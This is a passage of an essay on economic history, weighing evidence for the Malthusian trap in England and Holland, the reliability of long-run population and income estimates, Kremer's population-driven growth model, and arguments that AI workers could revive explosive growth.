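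- **Bones.** People who eat more meat, fish and dairy have more heavy nitrogen in their bones. Clark and McComb found high levels in medieval skeletons, but many came from priories or belonged to soldiers and sailors. At Wharram Percy, a deserted village in Yorkshire, the measure was 9.2, close to the 9.0 typical of poor countries today. Coventry weavers who died in 1820–47 had 12.1.

Estimates of Dutch wages and output conflict in a similar way. Jan Luiten van Zanden and Bas van Leeuwen estimate that output per person rose 2.75-fold between 1347 and the 1790s, yet Clark and McComb find no upward trend in day wages after 1450. Italy fits the Malthusian model better. It was richer than England before the Black Death and gained from the fall in population, but Broadberry finds that it lost those gains as its population recovered.

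### Separating productivity from plague

Wages alone cannot show whether technology was improving, because plague raised wages and population growth lowered them. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) tried to remove these effects using Clark's own series of real wages for unskilled builders and estimates of population.

Their starting point is the income equation of the Malthusian model, written in logarithms and applied to wages:

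ln w = constant + ln A − b · ln N

Here w is the real wage, A is productivity, N is population and b measures how steeply wages fall as population grows. One can calculate A from the other three. For example, if b is 0.7 and population grows by 10% while wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

Estimating b is difficult because wages also affect population. The Black Death helps because it killed people for reasons unrelated to the English economy. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because of the new law against higher wages, and estimated b at 0.70. This implies that losing a third of the population raised wages by about 30%, well short of the doubling Clark described.

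Even without a statistical model, population and wage figures suggest that English productivity did not improve between 1300 and 1630. The population halved and wages rose between 1300 and 1450, then the population grew and wages fell between 1450 and 1600. By 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and real wage as in 1300. If productivity had improved over those three centuries, the same number of people should have earned more. Wages began to rise for a given population during the seventeenth century.

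The full model adds capital, repeated plagues and the response of population to income. It also lets land become less important after 1760, when coal began to replace firewood and draught animals. The results are:

| Period | Productivity growth per decade | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | −1% to 1% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 3% to 8% |

With Humphries and Weisdorf's working year, the later rates rise to 3% and 6%, but growth still starts around 1600. The exact date is uncertain. A simpler version of the model gives a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. The last row also depends on how one treats coal. If land had stayed as important as before, productivity growth after 1800 would be 16% a decade instead of 5%.

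One weakness of the model is its assumption that wages reflect what workers produce. If employers had some power to hold wages down and gradually lost it, the resulting rise in wages would be wrongly counted as rising productivity.

These results support Clark on the Middle Ages. The high wages of the fifteenth century came from plague, and there is no sign of lasting technological progress before 1600. This is hard to reconcile with the steady development from the late Middle Ages that Broadberry's team describes, though incomes could still have grown because people worked more days each year.

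The results for the period after 1600 support Clark's critics. Productivity rose by nearly half before 1800, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues note that Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But higher productivity did not necessarily make labourers richer. Clark and McComb's figures show a farm labourer's real day wage rising by only about 9% between 1600–49 and 1793–96, because population growth offset most of the gain, as Malthus would have expected. Again, whether annual income rose much more than that depends on how the number of days worked per year changed.

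### Did higher incomes make the population grow?

The trap requires population to respond to income as well as wages to respond to population. Researchers often express the strength of the whole process as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a disturbance to disappear. Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson (2002) and Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills (2009) estimated it from English records beginning in 1540, and Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, calibrated a model of the English economy. The estimates vary enormously:

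| Estimate for England | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| Lee and Anderson | 107 |
| Deseau | 112 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, changing working year | 115 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, constant working year | 356 |
| Crafts and Mills | 431 |

Deseau also found that half-lives of around 120 years were the most common across a large set of countries, though some countries adjusted much faster or slower. Madsen and colleagues, writing for VoxEU, reported half-lives of only 11 to 12 years. Such fast adjustment is hard to reconcile with the century of high wages after 1348, unless new epidemics kept the population from recovering. Bouscasse and colleagues find that disease and other shocks continued to hold the population down until about 1500.

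Their evidence for Malthus's mechanism is stronger if Clark is wrong about the working year. If the working year was constant, as he assumes, they estimate that a 1% rise in income adds only 0.03 percentage points to population growth per decade, and the 95% range of −0.06 to 0.12 includes zero. With Humphries and Weisdorf's changing working year, which Clark rejects, the estimate is 0.09 and clearly above zero. This version can also explain most of England's population growth from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

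A slow response also allows long periods of prosperity. With the higher estimate, productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double wages even in a fully Malthusian economy. A half-life of 356 years is short enough to erase any single gain over the thousands of years that Clark's theory covers. But the English data from 1250 to 1860 span less than two such half-lives, too few to show whether incomes always returned to the same level.

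## How unusual does the flat line make the modern era?

Clark's draft opens with a hockey-stick graph of income per person, titled "World Economic History in One Picture". Graphs of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, have almost the same shape, but their early part means something different.

Even if income per person stayed level before industrialization, total output grew as fast as population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 900 million in 1800. On those figures, world output grew more than 200-fold. On Clark's account, income per person did not rise over this period, even though farming, writing, iron tools and printing all arrived.

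The scale of the graph also hides slow growth. Suppose income doubles between 1200 and 1800 and then rises another tenfold. On an ordinary scale, where each centimetre stands for the same number of dollars, the doubling takes up about 5% of the total rise and looks flat. It would take up 23% on a logarithmic scale, where each centimetre stands for the same percentage change. So Clark's graph would look much the same whether he or Broadberry's team is right about England.

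### How much of the line is measurement?

Many long-run graphs draw on Maddison's estimates of population and income, which go back to the year 1. He had almost no data on output for the early centuries, so he filled the gaps with assumptions. *The World Economy* (Brezis 2001), a largely admiring review, quotes some of them, including incomes of about $400 in the Americas throughout the first millennium and growth of 0.17% a year in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden from 1500 to 1820.

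In *A. Maddison*, a review of a later book, Clark called all the estimates for years before 1820 "fictions". Of Maddison's 27 income figures for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. Clark calculated that $400 a year buys three-quarters of a kilogram of bread a day, with nothing left for clothes or heat. In an economy that poor, an unskilled labourer would earn the equivalent of about 1.55 kg of bread a day, but English labourers in 1209 earned the equivalent of 7 kg.

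Maddison's assumed income floor of $400 keeps incomes flat through the first millennium and guarantees growth afterwards, because almost every society had more than that by 1820. Clark noted that the growth between the year 1 and 1820 disappears if the floor is $700. Maddison's numbers are therefore poor evidence for or against a flat line.

Estimates from ancient records have the same problem. Asterisk's *GDP* describes how Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen estimated Roman income at 680 kg of wheat per person a year, using three sources on wages and a single wheat price for a whole century in Roman Egypt. Converting this to dollars requires assuming that subsistence is 390 kg of wheat, worth $400. The result is about $700, but it would change in proportion to the dollar value assigned to subsistence.

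The population figures are not much firmer. Maddison relied heavily on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years before 1500. So did Kremer, whose populations DeLong (1998) used for the other main series of world output. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) judged most of the atlas's country figures before 1500 to be little more than guesses. The atlas gives 35% of countries an identical growth rate between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the rising curve they expected. They also often guessed a population from what they thought the local economy could support, so inferring the economy from the population is circular.

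This weakens the population half of Ashraf and Galor's test, which used the same atlas. It is also awkward for Clark, who infers the speed of early technological progress from population growth even though he called the atlas "largely a work of imagination" for the years before 1820.

### What compound growth rules out

Some conclusions do not depend on these estimates. Income doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, but takes about 400 years to double at 0.17%, the rate Broadberry's team found for England between 1270 and 1700. Even this slow growth cannot have gone on for long, because over 2,000 years it would multiply income by thirty.

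Income in England in 1688 was an estimated $1,400. If it had grown by 0.17% a year over the previous 2,000 years, it would have been $47 in 312 BC, when bare survival cost about $355. At that growth rate, income would have been at the survival level around AD 880. Steady growth at this rate could not have begun earlier unless long declines interrupted it.

At the modern rate of 2% a year, income would rise from $355 to $1,400 in about 70 years. An earlier society could have grown that fast for a lifetime, but two centuries of such growth would have made it far richer than any record suggests. So the modern era is highly unusual even if Clark's critics are right about England. They disagree with him about whether income rose slowly in the last few centuries before 1800, and growth that slow cannot extend far into the past.

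### Growth that stopped

Within those limits, incomes could still rise for decades at a time. In *Dating the Great Divergence*, Goldstone (2021) calls such periods efflorescences. New techniques spread, trade expands, and both population and income grow until the gains run out. His examples include Athens under Pericles, Song China and the Baghdad caliphate.

Holland is the best-documented case of growth before 1800. Between the 1540s and the 1590s, better ships, land drainage, peat fuel and wind power helped raise income per person by 56%, or about 0.9% a year, while the population grew by 37%. Yet in 1800–07, income per person was only 4.4% higher than in the 1590s.

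Goldstone reads the English output estimates the same way. Income per person rose 135% between 1270 and 1750, but nearly all the increase came in 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, when population was falling. Without those two periods, the gain over almost five centuries would have been 12%.

Broadberry (2020), replying to an earlier version with the same title, objected that Goldstone had merged two patterns. Incomes in Italy and Spain rose and then fell back, while those in Britain and Holland rose and then held steady, so that their next spurt began from a higher level. Goldstone had suggested that societies usually kept much of what they gained, but Broadberry pointed out that, if so, incomes would have trended upward through most of history.

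The arithmetic supports Broadberry. Three gains as large as Holland's, with no losses between them, would take a society from $400 to about $1,500, so few societies can have kept more than two or three such gains. His case is also stronger on eighteenth-century Britain, where his figures show income per person and population rising together. Even if farm output per person fell by a quarter between 1750 and 1800, as Goldstone assumed, income per person would still have grown by 0.20% a year. The earlier plateau after the Black Death is less certain because it depends on the disputed output estimates.

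Holland's record also shows that fast growth alone did not set the industrial era apart. In its best fifty years, Holland grew at close to the rate of a little over 1% a year that Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills found for Britain after 1822, but British growth continued.

### A gradual break and Clark's explanation

Crafts and Mills find that Britain's growth rate changed three times, rather than at a single turning point. Goldstone summarizes their estimates of growth in income per person as 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.74% from then until 1707, 0.27% until 1822, and over 1% afterwards. Clark, who had already rejected the idea of a sudden break, called the classic Industrial Revolution "a blip, an accident" on top of a much longer rise in the growth of knowledge.

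Clark looked for a cause that could work equally slowly. In his English records, the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. The economy had few new places at the top, so many of these children had to move down. Craftsmen's sons became labourers, and merchants' sons became petty traders. Clark argued that they kept middle-class habits such as patience and hard work, and passed them on through upbringing and perhaps genes. He cited falling interest rates and murder rates, longer working hours and the spread of literacy as signs of the change.

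Voth thought this was the book's least convincing idea. The evidence on family size came from parts of England in 1585–1638, which was too little to support claims about the whole world. To show that Asia was different, Clark compared rich Europeans in general with Chinese and Japanese nobles, but Europe's nobles did not have especially many surviving children either. Rich Chinese men often had concubines, so their advantage over the poor in surviving children should have been larger than that of rich Englishmen. Voth also doubted that habits needed to pass from parent to child, since people can learn them from others much faster.

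Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, argued in *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) that inherited advantages fade as descendants drift back towards the average. This is a serious problem for Clark's argument if it depends on one successful generation, but less so if richer families have more children in every generation, because the average itself can then keep moving. Clark would still need to show that these families passed down patience or diligence. Counts of surviving children cannot show that, and literacy and interest rates could have changed for many other reasons.

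### More people, more ideas

In Kremer's explanation, a larger population should improve technology faster because it has more potential inventors, and everyone can use an invention once someone has made it. In the Malthusian model, better technology then supports a larger population. This explanation does not require people's habits to change.

The result follows from the income equation used earlier, y = A(T/N)^b. Keep land T fixed and suppose population N adjusts fast enough to hold income at subsistence. Technology A must then rise in proportion to N^b, which means that

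growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / b

If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people:

growth rate of A = c · N

where c measures inventiveness per person. Substituting this into the first equation gives

growth rate of N = (c/b) · N

A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Mathematically, this hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a definite date. In Kremer's main estimate, each additional billion people raises annual growth by about 0.52 percentage points. On that estimate, a population of 900 million in 1800 would have become infinite around 2012. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve in 1960 and gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, presumably choosing the exact day as a joke.

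Population growth instead began to slow after the 1960s. Kremer's fuller model allows for this. In it, population takes time to respond to income, so income begins to rise as technology speeds up, and people have fewer children once incomes are high. Oded Galor and David Weil argued in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) that faster technological change also makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Economists use the term "unified growth theory" for theories that cover both the trap and the escape. In these models, the flat line for income and the Industrial Revolution are parts of one process, which was speeding up long before incomes rose.

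Kremer's most original evidence comes from places that lost contact when rising seas cut land bridges around 10,000 BC. By 1500, technology was most advanced in the Old World, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their land areas. The Tasmanians lacked even bone needles and spear-throwers. The population of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. The pattern fits the theory well, but there are only five cases, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farm.

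Kremer's evidence from world population is weaker than it looks. It shows growth speeding up from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.061% between then and 1500. But if the atlas's figure for the year 1 is a third below a true number of 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. Kremer argued that random errors would make his pattern harder to find, but Guinnane argues that the errors are not random.

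### From birth rates to AI workers

For writers on AI, the important part of this history is the feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, fast enough to double in under three years. He argues that for 10,000 years extra output led to more workers as well as more capital and technology. Falling birth rates then broke the link between output and the number of workers. If AI systems could do the work of people, companies could restore that link by using extra output to build more computers.

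The resulting economy would be partly Malthusian. Companies would keep adding AI workers until each earned only enough to pay for its chips and electricity, much as villagers in the Malthusian model multiply until each earns only enough to live on.

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this history to argue that current growth cannot last. In *This Can't Go On*, he notes that growth of a few percent a year feels normal but is close to the fastest ever. Another 8,200 years at 2% would multiply output by about 3 × 10^70, which he says would require several economies as large as today's for every available atom. Critics replied that people can produce more value without using more material. The backward calculation is harder to dispute, because nobody could live on the $47 a year it gives. Neither calculation shows whether growth will speed up or slow down.

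David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, tried to answer that question statistically. In his model, the growth rate of world output depends on output raised to some power. A power of zero means steady exponential growth, and any power above zero means output reaches infinity in a finite time. He estimated a power of about 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. In the latest version, Roodman (2026) finds an explosion of output "all but inevitable", with a median date of 2047, though he does not treat this as a literal forecast. An earlier version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), showed that an explosion can turn into a collapse if natural resources can run down. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

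In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for a long acceleration. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thought the data fitted a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as well.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use, but he was not persuaded that growth had come in jumps. A model with separate eras needs more adjustable numbers, and it fits the period since 1500 badly because growth kept accelerating during that time. Roodman added in his reply that Garfinkel had mainly tested Kremer's power of one, although any power above zero also implies growth that accelerates without limit. He conceded that growth may have come in bursts. When he fitted his model only to data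 up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820.

If growth has come in jumps, it could still accelerate again. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) described history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. He extrapolated from the few past transitions to suggest that output could double in days or weeks in the next era, but so few cases are weak evidence for such a large change.

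Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the data. Without reliable figures before 1500, the case for a long acceleration rests mostly on the modern speed-up, which could have continued an old trend or begun a new one. But Davidson's argument about AI workers could still hold without the old trend if the feedback is strong enough, which depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

If each advance in Kremer's model makes the next one harder, technology A grows at the rate c · N / A^θ, where N is population and a larger θ means the difficulty rises faster. Population then grows at a rate proportional to N^(1−bθ), where b is land's share of income, so growth accelerates only if bθ is less than one. In a farming economy where land earns a third of income, this requires θ to be below 3. Garfinkel noted that with more recent data on one key parameter, Kremer's model may no longer produce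 acceleration.

In an economy of AI workers, b becomes the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can increase, such as land, minerals and work that only people can do. If that share is 10%, growth accelerates for any θ below 10. If people remain essential to half of all work, the limit drops to 2 or less. The dispute about explosive growth therefore depends more on how completely AI can replace human work than on the size of the population in the year 1.
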